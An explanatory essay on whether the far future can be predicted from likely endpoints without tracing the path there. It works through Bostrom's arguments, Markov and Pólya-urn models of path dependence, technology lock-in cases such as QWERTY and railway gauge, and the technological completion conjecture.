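# Reasoning about the far future from its endpoints: when the path can be ignored and when it cannot

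## What endpoint-based reasoning is

Endpoint-based reasoning about the far future means arguing directly about the condition civilisation will finally reach, with little or no account of the events that lead there. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) compares humanity to a traveller. Her whereabouts may be very hard to guess an hour after she sets out, but after five hours she is at her destination, as anyone who knew her plans could have predicted. Bostrom infers that predictability need not fall as the distance in time grows. He suggests that the very long-term future of humanity "may be relatively easy to predict" because the natural sciences can study it, especially through physical eschatology, the branch of cosmology concerned with the final fate of the universe and of whatever lives in it. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Forecast for the Next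 Eon* that cosmology could become a practical matter long before the universe runs down, if an intelligent community wants to make the most of its potential.

Bostrom is right to write "may", because the comparison is weaker than it first seems. We can predict the traveller's arrival because we know that she chose a destination, that there is a way to get there, and that five hours leaves room for a missed connection. It isn't obvious what the corresponding facts about humanity would be. So the comparison shows that a process's later state *can* be easier to predict than its earlier ones, but doesn't settle whether history is such a process. Bostrom's general position is also modest, since he treats predictability as a matter of degree. On his view, the future is already partly predictable if we can rule out even one scenario, or give a reason to think one set of probabilities less sensible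 than another.

Bostrom was answering *Nanotechnology and Societal Transformation* (2001), in which the science policy scholars Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz discussed how society should prepare for engineering at the scale of molecules. They called predicting the future of nanotechnology and its effects an impossible task, but said people could still prepare without accurate predictions. In their view, preparation requires a base of knowledge, a capacity to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and institutions healthy enough to adapt in time.

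Bostrom replies that every item on the list relies on prediction. Lessons from the past help only if they will still apply, attention to the present is useful only if present trends bear on what happens next, and picking out a resilient institution means forecasting how it will behave under strain. This seems right, but a little unfair to the people he is answering. Bostrom presents them as calling predictability "irrelevant" and as an example of the view that we should give up prediction altogether. But the belief they dismissed as irrelevant was that we cannot prepare *because* we cannot predict, and they themselves recommended case histories of older technologies to help anticipate how society will respond to new ones. The predictions he finds in their list are also mostly short-range ones, which people can correct as they go, so someone could accept them all and still doubt that anybody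 knows the long-run outcome.

### Endpoints and paths

An *endpoint* is a condition that civilisation reaches and then stays in or near for most of its remaining time. Extinction is an endpoint, and so is a political order that lasts as long as there is anyone to live under it. A golden age that ends after three centuries is too brief to count, and predicting it would be no guide to what comes afterwards. A *path* is the sequence of events and intermediate states between now and an endpoint.

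*Endpoint-based reasoning* draws conclusions about the far future from arguments that use little or no information about the path. *Path-based reasoning* works forward step by step from the present. Crow and Sarewitz give an example of path-based reasoning. They write that early nanotechnology will probably be good at detecting things, so medical sensors may allow doctors to draw up predictive health profiles of individuals. Insurers will want those profiles. But health insurance spreads risk over people whose individual prospects nobody knows, so the profiles could undermine it. Each step depends on the one before, and a reader can dispute any of them.

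Bostrom's argument about recurrent collapse is an example of endpoint-based reasoning. He sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, a plateau at or not far above today's level, a "posthuman" condition in which technology has fundamentally altered human life, and recurrent collapse, in which civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds. He thinks the last of these is unlikely to continue indefinitely. Suppose each cycle carries some chance of ending the pattern, either through extinction or through a breakthrough to the posthuman level. Unless that chance shrinks towards zero quickly enough from one cycle to the next, the pattern will eventually end with probability one. The argument does not depend on what causes each collapse or how many there are.

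Most real arguments mix the two kinds of reasoning. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave a nearly pure example of endpoint-based reasoning in 1983, when he declared a technological "singularity" inevitable. He meant, roughly, a runaway acceleration of technology that transforms or ends human affairs as we know them. According to Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, Vinge was more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would come about. He wrote that the process "cannot yet be predicted" but was also "not important". His 1993 paper, however, named three mechanisms: steadily accelerating progress, an "intelligence explosion" driven by superintelligent machines, and the human desire for competitive advantage.

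### What could exist, what will exist and what to aim for

Claims about endpoints come in three kinds. They are easy to run together, and they need quite different evidence.

Some endpoint claims are about what *could* exist. In a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, the engineer Eric Drexler describes a method he calls exploratory engineering, which works out the "timeless implications of known physical law". His example is the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed that rockets could carry people beyond the Earth before anyone could build such a rocket. The evidence for such a claim is a calculation from established physics, or now perhaps a computer simulation. Historical trends and people's intentions to build the thing have no bearing on it.

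Other claims concern what *will* eventually exist. One example is Drexler's First Law, as given in Edge's *Drexler's Law*: "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." The law implies that civilisation will eventually reach technological maturity, the condition in which it has obtained nearly all the technological capabilities that physics allows. Someone who makes this claim needs more than a calculation of what physics allows. They also need a reason to think that research will go on long enough, that no catastrophe or deliberate halt will end it for good, and that effort can overcome the remaining obstacles. Even then, the claim concerns only capabilities. As Bostrom points out, a civilisation may use a capability in many ways, or never use it.

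Other claims are about what we *should* aim for. Crow and Sarewitz want to reverse science policy so that it starts with the social outcomes people want, such as an equitable distribution of the benefits of science and technology. If we take that as a lasting condition, it is an endpoint, though not a forecast. Part of the case for it has to be an argument about values, which observation cannot settle. The rest needs evidence that the condition is attainable, that it would last, and that something we can do now makes it more likely. This last claim is a conditional prediction ("if we do this, that will follow"), so even people who distrust forecasts have to make predictions when they argue for a goal. Bostrom explicitly counts conditional predictions among the beliefs about the future that we should try to improve.

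It is a mistake to use evidence for one kind of claim to support another, such as treating proof that something is possible as proof that it will happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against a similar mistake, moving from the plausible possibility that AI does serious harm to the much stronger conclusion that it could eliminate humanity or permanently curtail its future. People also commonly make the opposite mistake, treating doubts about when a technology will arrive as doubts about whether it is possible. Bostrom asks people who doubt that some radical technology will ever arrive whether they doubt its feasibility or only the timescale, and whether they would still doubt it given 50, 200 or 10,000 years. The question is fair, since many objections do turn out to be about dates. But it is persuasive largely because 10,000 years is so long, and a sceptic might reasonably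 answer that 10,000 years of continued research is itself a large assumption.

### Why endpoint claims are coarse

An endpoint claim usually names a broad class of outcomes and leaves the date open. Both features make it easier to get right. If every outcome in a narrow class *A* also belongs to a broader class *B*, then

$$P(A) \le P(B),$$

so a forecaster can always gain probability by widening the class. An open date works in the same way, because "eventually" covers every particular year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that humanity runs a constant risk *r* of extinction each year. The probability that extinction happens within *T* years is

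$$P(T) = 1-(1-r)^T.$$

With *r* at one in ten thousand, this comes to about 1% for the next century, 63% for the next 10,000 years and more than 99.99% for the next 100,000. The forecaster who moves from the first figure to the last has learned nothing new about the world. (The sum does assume that *r* stays constant. If the risk falls steeply enough, *P(T)* can stay well below one for ever, and Bostrom thinks the risk might fall a good deal once civilisation has spread over several solar systems. So even a claim this coarse can depend on something that happens along the way.)

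Endpoint-based reasoning sacrifices information. Bostrom remarks that unless the human species lasts literally forever, it will at some time cease to exist. That is true, but almost nobody could act on it. To discuss extinction usefully, he has to narrow the claim, so he separates dying out from changing into a successor species and sets a horizon of a hundred thousand years.

Bostrom's shorter essay of the same title, an entry in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, shows most clearly how much a coarse claim can leave out. He imagines a civilisation with advanced machines expanding into space. Seen from outside, he writes, the process might be very simple: a sphere of technology centred on the Earth, growing in all directions at a significant fraction of the speed of light. What happens inside the sphere, including what kinds of lives it holds and whether it holds any experience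 at all, would depend on initial conditions and on how the process develops. Nearly everything people care about is inside it. Bostrom had made a similar forecast in 1998, in his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. To add detail to that forecast, he turned to the values of the people who will create the first superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains. Who those people are and what they value at the time are facts about the path.

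Breadth can also hide differences between bad outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints and describes any future state by three components,

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{state}} = (S_{\text{bio}},\, C_{\text{civ}},\, H_{\text{agency}}),$$

which stand for biological survival, the capacity of civilisation, and meaningful human agency. A forecaster who predicts "existential catastrophe" would be right if everyone died. The same forecaster could be right if billions of people lived on, permanently without any say in their future. Someone trying to prevent the catastrophe would want to know which of these to expect.

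Another weakness of a claim without a date is that nobody learns from it. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide system of long-range prediction, points out that forecasters get neither incentive nor feedback from a prediction whose correctness no one can determine. A distant date helps only a little, since hardly anyone will work for a reward that comes decades later. Dated forecasts of the singularity can be checked. Bostrom notes that I. J. Good in 1965 expected it before 2000, Vinge in 1993 expected it before 2023, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2005 expected it by 2045. Good's forecast was clearly wrong once 2000 arrived without a singularity, but no date could disprove the claim that one will come at some time.

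### The objection, and the stake of longtermism

Critics hold that nobody can reliably foresee an endpoint without also foreseeing a path to it. They argue that someone who cannot describe a path cannot tell what might block it or lead away from it, and that any confidence that remains comes from the vagueness of the claim. The philosopher Karl Popper made an earlier, related argument against historical prediction.

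Endpoint-based reasoning is important for longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future matter most, or matter greatly, in deciding what to do now. In the strong form that Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney discuss in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, impact on the far future is "the most important feature of our actions today". In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley begin their case for longtermism with the enormous number of people who could live in the future, and add that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens.

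In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney examines the worry that our effects on the far future are so nearly impossible to predict that the expected value of our actions depends mainly on near-term considerations, however important the far future is. One answer, given in *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, is that longtermists need not predict the far future in any detail. They can try to steer towards or away from attractor states, which are conditions that tend to persist for a very long time once civilisation is in them. Some of these, such as extinction, could begin fairly soon. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) also focus on the choice among persistent states when they ask whether anyone can significantly affect the far future.

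This answer replaces a detailed forecast with a claim about endpoints, namely that certain states last. Longtermists need that claim to be reliable even though they know little about the millennia in between. They also need the choice of state to still be open. If civilisation will reach the same endpoint whatever anyone does now, the endpoint may be easy to predict, but longtermists have no reason to act on the prediction.

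## When the end of a process can be known without its path

Whether we can predict the end of a process without following it depends on the kind of process. Small mathematical models help because we can write down every rule and see exactly which facts a forecaster would have needed. Several of the models below are Markov chains. A Markov chain has a set of possible states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, which depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. The numbers are only illustrations.

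### When the starting point stops mattering

Imagine a country that is always either open to foreign trade (state A) or closed to it (state B). In any century, an open country closes with probability 0.1 and a closed country opens with probability 0.3. Let $a_n$ be the probability that the country is open after *n* centuries. It can be open in the following century either because it was open and stayed open, which has probability 0.9, or because it was closed and then opened. So

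$$a_{n+1} = 0.9\,a_n + 0.3\,(1-a_n) = 0.3 + 0.6\,a_n.$$

The long-run value is the one that this rule leaves unchanged. Solving $a = 0.3 + 0.6a$ gives $a = 0.75$, so in the long run the country is open with probability 0.75 and closed with probability 0.25. Subtracting 0.75 from both sides of the rule shows how fast it gets there:

$$a_{n+1} - 0.75 = 0.6\,(a_n - 0.75), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a_n = 0.75 + 0.6^n\,(a_0 - 0.75).$$

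Every century multiplies the remaining distance from 0.75 by 0.6, whichever side the country started on.

| Centuries | Chance of being open, if it started open | Chance of being open, if it started closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| 2 | 84% | 48% | 36 points |
| 5 | 76.9% | 69.2% | 7.8 points |
| 10 | 75.2% | 74.5% | 0.6 points |

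After ten centuries, knowing how the country started changes the forecast by only about 0.6 percentage points. Someone who ignores the path is hoping for this kind of convergence.

In the column for a country that starts open, our confidence that it is open falls from 100% today to 90% in the next century and 75% in the distant future. Convergence has made the starting point irrelevant without making the future more certain. The country goes on opening and closing forever, and we can predict only the share of time it spends in each condition, for which we need both rates. If the chance of closing were 0.15 instead of 0.1, the long-run share of open centuries would fall from three quarters to two thirds. So the effect of opening the country once fades, but a lasting change in one of the rates permanently changes the share of time it is open.

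This country is a simple case of the Ergodic Theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, considers one of the most important and neglected results in historical analysis. The theorem covers systems that have a finite number of states, move between them by rules that never change, and can get from any state to any other, however unlikely or roundabout the route. Any such system has just one long-run distribution, whatever its history. (A system that alternates strictly between A and B also qualifies. There the starting state does determine the state in every later period, but the long-run shares are still half and half.)

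Page gives the example of American expansion westward, supposing for the sake of argument that the "manifest destiny" of 1840s politicians was real. Which regions filled up first would have depended on whether farmers, ranchers, trappers or gold seekers went first. But people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. In such a case, history affects the intermediate steps but not the endpoint.

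Page says the theorem "raises the bar quite high" for anyone who claims that history matters in the long run. I think the bar is just as high for anyone who claims the opposite, because they need a reason to think that the rules stay the same.

It is doubtful that a civilisation's chances of moving from one state to another stay fixed. The chance that a country closes itself to trade was surely different before and after the steamship, which people invented along the way. Page notes that some events may change the rules themselves.

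### Permanent states

Now suppose that each century a society in a temporary condition has a 0.02 chance of entering a permanent good state and a 0.01 chance of entering a permanent bad one. Otherwise it stays as it is. States that a system can never leave are called absorbing states (extinction is the usual example). The chance that the society is still in its temporary condition after *n* centuries is $0.97^n$, which is about 5% after 100 centuries and keeps falling towards zero.

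To find the chance that the society ends up in the good state, add up the chances that it enters that state in the first century, the second, and so on:

$$0.02\,(1 + 0.97 + 0.97^2 + \cdots) = \frac{0.02}{0.02+0.01} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If the chance of entering the bad state rises from 0.01 to 0.015 per century, the same sum gives the good state a probability of 0.02/0.035, or about 57%, almost ten percentage points lower than before. The chance that the society has settled within 100 centuries rises only from 95% to 97%. A forecaster with only a rough idea of the rates could therefore be right that the society will settle. Predicting where it will settle needs much better evidence, because a difference of half a percentage point per century changes the odds this much, and nobody could measure that difference by watching one society that leaves its temporary condition only once.

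The ratio of the two rates determines a society's chance of ending in each state, and the time it takes to settle depends on their sum. If both of the original rates were halved, two thirds of societies would still end in the good state, but 22% would remain unsettled after 100 centuries.

The claim that the society will settle holds only if its chance of leaving the temporary condition doesn't shrink too quickly, and Bostrom's argument against endless cycles of collapse has the same limit. If that chance starts at 3% per century and halves every century, the society has about a 94% chance of never leaving.

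The end states also have to be truly permanent. Suppose that a society in the good state has a 0.001 chance per century of falling into the bad one, and that societies never leave the bad state. About 63% of the societies that reach the good state will have lost it 1,000 centuries later, and practically all of them eventually will. We can safely ignore this chance over a few dozen centuries, but over a million centuries it is the most important number in the model.

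Aaron Bramson's *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) gives exact definitions for systems of this kind. An attractor is a single state that the system never leaves, or a group of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of states from which the system is certain to end up in that attractor. If we know a system is in a basin, we can ignore the rest of its path. The society in its temporary condition is in neither basin, since both permanent states are still possible.

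Bramson also proves that every such system has at least one attractor, so the claim that civilisation will end up in an attractor is much weaker than it sounds. Even the country that opens and closes for ever has one, made up of both its states. The claim becomes informative only when someone specifies which states the attractor contains.

Bramson calls a move critical if it reduces the number of states that the system can still reach. When the society enters either permanent state, that number falls from three to one. This is close to lock-in, but Bramson counts possible states regardless of how likely they are. An event that cut the chance of the good state from 67% to 0.1% would clearly be lock-in, but it would not change Bramson's count.

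### Settling at a level that chance decides

Some processes are certain to settle but could settle almost anywhere. The standard example is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. At each step, you draw a ball at random, then put it back with another of the same colour.

The first draw changes the maroon share from a half to either two thirds or one third. After two draws the urn holds four balls, and the chance that three of them are maroon is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of three brown balls is the same, which leaves 1/3 for an even split. Likewise, after any number of draws, every possible mixture is equally likely. But each draw matters less than the one before. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, a single draw can't move the share by even a tenth of a percentage point, and the share settles down.

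Before the first draw, then, we know that the maroon share will converge but know nothing about where. It could settle at 3% or 80%. Later, someone who finds 70 maroon balls among 100 can predict a final share of about 70%, with a standard deviation of less than five points. They can do this by looking in the urn, without having watched the earlier draws.

A small change to the rule gives the opposite result. In what Page calls the Balancing Process, each draw adds a ball of the *other* colour. If 60% of the balls are maroon, maroon draws are more common, and each one adds a brown ball, so the share always returns to a half. Every draw still depends on earlier draws, as in Pólya's urn, but the long-run share does not. Page complains that scholars often show that one event depended on earlier events and then conclude that history changed the long-run outcome, which doesn't follow.

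In the usual sense, a process is path-dependent if its endpoint depends on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Page calls this "equilibrium dependence" and uses "path" more strictly. Pólya's urn ends up with the same contents whether a brown draw comes before or after three maroon ones. Page calls such a process "phat-dependent" (an anagram of "path"), because past events matter but their order doesn't, and keeps "path-dependent" for cases in which the order can matter too. If jurors speak in turn and each considers only how many have said "guilty" so far, the order is irrelevant, but it matters if they also care who spoke first. The simplest case is a state-dependent process, such as a Markov chain, in which the current state, one of a fixed, finite set, contains everything relevant about the past.

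How much history a forecaster needs to collect depends on whether the order of events matters. A count of past events is enough for Pólya's urn, where order doesn't matter, but a process in which it does may require the full sequence.

People often explain path dependence by increasing returns, meaning that the more often something happens, the more likely it becomes. Page shows that a process can have increasing returns without being path dependent. In one of Page's urn models, drawing either colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn again, but the effect is so much stronger for brown that brown always takes over, so the endpoint is predictable. Before concluding that a self-reinforcing process could end anywhere, we need to compare the strengths of the competing feedbacks.

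### Technologies, keyboards and railways

Economists took up these ideas in the 1980s to explain why one technology beats another. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) opens with the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone has a reason to join it. We can be confident that all the drivers will end up on the same side, but we can't predict which side.

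Arthur's main model has two technologies and two types of buyer, who arrive in random order. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a version with numbers in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the debate. At first, half the buyers get a payoff of 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, and the other half get the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff by one. Once either technology leads by more than 20 adoptions, even the buyers who naturally prefer the other do better with the leader, and from then on everybody chooses it.

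Until then, A's lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. Such a random walk is certain to cross one of the two thresholds eventually, so one technology will take the whole market. With these numbers, each has an even chance. If adoption lowers payoffs instead, buyers choose whichever technology is behind once the lead crosses a threshold. This pushes the lead back towards zero, and the market ends up evenly divided. Buyers have the same initial tastes and arrive just as randomly in both versions, so the direction of the feedback decides whether we can predict the final shares. Arthur adds that monopoly is no longer guaranteed if the gains from adoption eventually run out.

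The most famous real example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters of an early typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming, and the arrangement was nearly in its modern form by 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 of these machines, and inventors were already designing typewriters that avoided the problem. When touch typing arrived, its teachers adapted it to QWERTY from the beginning. Typists had a reason to learn the keyboard that offices already owned, which gave offices more reason to buy it. Changing the machines was also cheaper than retraining the typists. David compares this to a generalised form of Pólya's urn with stronger feedback, in which one colour eventually takes over completely but nobody can tell in advance which.

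David also argued that the world had settled on the wrong keyboard. The layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932 was supposed to be much faster, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the gains repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis reject this conclusion in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. They distinguish three claims that people make about path dependence and illustrate them with video recorders. If the VHS and Beta formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was arbitrary but harmless ("first-degree" path dependence). If Beta turned out to be better but nobody could have known this at the time, the choice was regrettable but not a mistake ("second-degree"). The market made an avoidable error only if people could have known that Beta was better and had a feasible way of switching to it ("third-degree"). Liebowitz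 and Margolis think such errors are hard to find.

Much of this dispute doesn't affect forecasting. If two formats are equally good and the winner depends on chance, the outcome is efficient but still unpredictable. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that models based on efficiency can't be expected to predict which of several equally efficient options will win. In his 1997 reply, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David likewise holds that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

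Liebowitz and Margolis's point about foresight matters more. In Arthur's second example, technology A starts with a payoff of 10 and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. B would overtake A after 30 adoptions of each, but buyers who look only at today's payoffs all choose A, so nobody adopts B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner could sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. If people can see which outcome is better and can profit from bringing it about, early accidents matter much less. Puffert answers that the interesting cases are those in which people do *not* know the later payoffs, which is common with new technologies. Both points seem right, so an endpoint argument about human affairs may rest on an assumption about how much people can foresee and coordinate.

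The evidence has weakened David's view that QWERTY was inferior and, less clearly, the view that it was locked in. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis found the experiments behind Dvorak's claimed advantage dubious, and cited studies that put the advantage at no more than 2–6%. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, compared how well different layouts would have prevented jams on an 1896 Remington. Adjacent typebars were the most likely to jam, so Kay counted how often *A Tale of Two Cities* contains pairs of letters with adjacent typebars. Kay found 158 cases with QWERTY, 5,099 with Dvorak's layout and 9,649 with an alphabetical one. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, conclude that QWERTY was a near-optimal design for its time and no accident of history.

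The counts are good evidence that QWERTY suited the machine it was made for. They don't show whether it would still have won if the first touch-typing teachers had chosen another keyboard, or why it stayed in use after typebars were gone. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's argument about typing instruction either.

Railway gauge is a cleaner case. Puffert traces the standard width of 4 feet 8½ inches to the engineer George Stephenson, who had used it on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, but new lines needed to connect to old ones, and over half of the world's railway routes now have Stephenson's gauge. Someone in 1820 could have worked out that connected lines would tend to share a gauge, but would have had to know about Stephenson to predict its width.

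### Why a later state can be easier to predict

An atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute. The probability that it has decayed after *t* minutes is

$$P(t) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^t.$$

Our uncertainty about whether a radioactive atom has decayed rises at first and then almost disappears. If the atom's half-life is one minute, the chance that it has decayed after one second is about 1%, so we can confidently predict that it will still be intact. After one minute the chance is 50%, and we can do no better than guess. After ten minutes it is 99.9%, and after an hour the chance that the atom has survived is less than one in a billion billion.

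We can know the end of a process without knowing its path when all the possible paths lead to the same state. The atom might decay after ten seconds, forty seconds or five minutes, and its state at one minute depends on which of these happens. By the end of the hour it has decayed in all three cases, so we don't need to know when. Bostrom's traveller is another example. We can't ignore the path of the country that opens and closes, because its possible paths never merge in a single state.

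The atom is also an unusually easy case. It can't return to its original state, its chance of decaying doesn't change as it ages, and physicists know that chance because they have observed enormous numbers of identical atoms. None of this can be assumed about civilisation, and we have only one civilisation to observe.

Chaos can make later states harder to predict even when nothing is random, because small errors in measuring the starting state grow, a property called sensitivity to initial conditions. Suppose we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1 and drop any whole number before the decimal point, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Each step doubles any error in our measurement of the starting number, so an error of one part in a million grows to cover the whole range after about 20 steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately lets us predict only ten more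 steps.

Yet for almost every starting number, the sequence spends half its time below 0.5 in the long run. So chaos can make the exact state unpredictable while the long-run average stays predictable. Climate projections rely on the same distinction. A tiny difference limits prediction more when it decides between several permanent outcomes. Arthur compares a market with increasing returns to a pencil balanced on its point. We know the pencil will end up lying flat, but not in which direction.

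Page warns against confusing chaos with the kind of path dependence found in Pólya's urn. In a chaotic system, the starting point determines everything that follows, but we can't measure it precisely enough to predict the outcome. In the urn, we couldn't predict the final share even if we knew the first two balls perfectly, because the draws that decide it haven't happened yet. Page gives the common law as an example of early events influencing later ones without determining them, since judges give weight to old precedents but sometimes overturn them.

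The remaining problem is that convergence can be slow. If both rates in the example of the open and closed country are divided by 100, the long-run shares are still 75% and 25%, but the influence of the starting state shrinks by a factor of only 0.996 per century. After ten centuries 96% of it is left, and it takes about 173 centuries to halve. The forecast of 75% is correct in the long run but almost useless for the next thousand years. Page makes the same point about systems with so many states that they take too long to reach equilibrium, which makes the equilibrium "a meaningless prediction".

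Slow convergence can also mislead people looking backwards. A historian with a thousand years of records from this country would probably conclude that its starting state had permanently fixed its character. Galbraith and Kay observe that some of what looks like path dependence is just slow change.

### What an endpoint argument needs

For an argument about civilisation's endpoint to succeed without an account of the path, all of these conditions have to hold:

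- The categories in the argument capture everything that affects what happens next. If some "open" countries are much likelier to close than others, a single rate for all of them will give the wrong answer.
- Civilisation will actually leave its present condition, and its chance of doing so does not shrink so fast that it might stay there for ever.
- Nearly all the likely paths lead to the same endpoint. Failing that, we know the relative chances of the different endpoints and claim no more than those odds.
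- The endpoint lasts. Any chance of leaving it has to be small enough to ignore over the whole period that the argument covers.
- The rules of change stay the same, or they change in ways that we can foresee. This includes changes that people make on purpose once they see where things are heading.
- The prediction is about something that chance events and small errors in our knowledge of the present cannot overturn.
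- Civilisation reaches the endpoint early enough for the prediction to matter, with most of the period of interest still to come.

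## Arguments from the limits of physics and technology

The laws of physics are the best candidate for rules that stay the same whatever people do. If technology keeps improving, it must eventually reach the limits they set, and the point where it stops might not depend on who made the improvements or in what order. Bostrom developed this idea into his technological completion conjecture.

### The technological completion conjecture

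Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually have "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible in this sense if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture is about capabilities, so it doesn't imply that someone will build every possible device. Airships and jets, for example, are two ways of getting the same capability, crossing an ocean by air.

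The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states the idea more broadly, covering all the technological capabilities that physics allows. That version is much easier to refute, because a single trivial capability that nobody ever developed would refute it. Technological maturity is looser than either version. It requires only nearly all capabilities, so a civilisation could be mature even if the conjecture had a few exceptions.

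Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines where the piles grow first, but if you keep pouring, the box fills up. He suggests research might behave this way because people may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or because general advances in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The comparison depends on sand sliding sideways. If the box had high internal walls, sand poured on one side might never reach the other, and we can't learn from the analogy whether research has similar barriers.

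Take one capability on Bostrom's list, control over the biochemistry of ageing. To conclude that humanity will eventually have it, we need four premises:

- Some technology that physics allows would provide it.
- Research continues for long enough.
- The research finds that technology.
- Nothing permanently stops people from developing it.

The conjecture applies only if research continues, so Bostrom doesn't have to argue there that it will, and he is far from certain of this. In 2002 he suggested that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, though some of these disasters, such as a permanent tyranny, might not stop research.

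This condition may also be too weak. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of David Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis points out that computer hardware improved because people put more and more effort into designing it. If each advance is harder than the last, a civilisation that only keeps its effort steady will slow down. Suppose that a capability is 1,000 steps away and the first step takes ten years. If every step takes that long, the whole sequence takes 10,000 years. If each step takes 1% longer than the one before, it takes about 21 million years. Bostrom's answer to this sort of difficulty is that a long series of feasible steps only causes delay. That is true, but civilisation has plenty of time to end during a delay of 21 million years.

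Bostrom allows that research could continue for ever and still miss something, such as an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, which nobody could build by trial and error or by testing its parts separately. He discusses this case when he argues that technology won't level off permanently a little above today's level. It is little threat to that argument, because such barriers would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and every other route to a radically different human condition. But a single important capability behind such a barrier would make the completion conjecture false.

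For a permanent ban to work, enough people would have to want it, and it would have to bind every country and underground movement for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom notes in his shorter essay that, in the past, a country that halted its own growth risked invasion or forced reform by countries that hadn't. But he also describes a "singleton", a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level, which would have no outside competitor. With good enough surveillance, it might not have to fear revolt either. Such a government could forbid one technology and encourage all the others. Research would continue, so the condition would hold, but the conclusion would be false.

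Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, object that society shapes technologies as they develop, and that a technological future seems unavoidable mainly to people with tunnel vision. This is a strong objection to forecasts for the next few decades. But it works against claims about what people will *eventually* be able to do only if social resistance lasts about as long as civilisation does.

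### What the condition already contains

Bostrom rightly says that the conjecture is not a tautology, since people might search for ever without success or never develop something they could have developed. But he describes someone who rejects its condition as believing that research will stop "before the enterprise is complete". On that reading, a civilisation that meets the condition must either complete the enterprise or go on for ever without completing it. The condition therefore excludes extinction, lasting collapse and general stagnation, which are probably the main reasons anyone would expect technology to fall short.

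The word "effectively" could exclude even more. Suppose scientists work on a problem for 100,000 years without success. A defender of the conjecture might reply that their efforts had "effectively" ceased. If that reply were allowed, no evidence could count against the conjecture. It has content only if we can tell whether research is continuing without looking at whether it succeeds.

To get a forecast, we have to put the condition back in:

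$$P(\text{completion}) = P(\text{research lasts}) \times P(\text{completion} \mid \text{research lasts}).$$

Someone who is 95% sure of the conjecture but only 60% sure that research will last long enough should be 57% confident that humanity will complete its technology. Almost all of the doubt is about whether research will last long enough, which the conjecture does not cover. Estimating that probability requires thinking about wars, governments and accidents, which are all parts of the path.

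### Exploratory engineering

Drexler's exploratory engineering is a way to test the first premise, that physics allows the capability. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler comparing it to the conceptual phase of ordinary design. Exploratory engineers, however, sketch designs to find a lower bound on what future technology could do, not to build them.

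Rockets show how this works. The speed that a rocket gains depends on the speed of its exhaust and on how much of its mass is fuel:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}.$$

Here $v_e$ is the exhaust speed, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the rocket's masses before and after it burns its fuel. In modern figures, reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The rocket must therefore start out about 8.5 times as heavy as it finishes. Only 12% of the launch mass is then available for engines, tanks and everything else, which leaves very little margin. But if two stages each provide half the speed, each needs a mass ratio of only 2.9, and the rocket can drop the first stage once it is empty.

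According to a book review at Fourmilab, Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that a multistage rocket burning these fuels could reach orbit, although he did not know how to build the engines, tanks or guidance system.

His result was not a forecast, because the equation contains no country, budget or date, and more accurate figures for the exhaust speed wouldn't supply them. To predict spaceflight, Tsiolkovsky would have needed further premises about what people would want and pay for. (His is also a single case, which people remember because it succeeded, so it can't tell us how often early claims about flight and spaceflight came true.)

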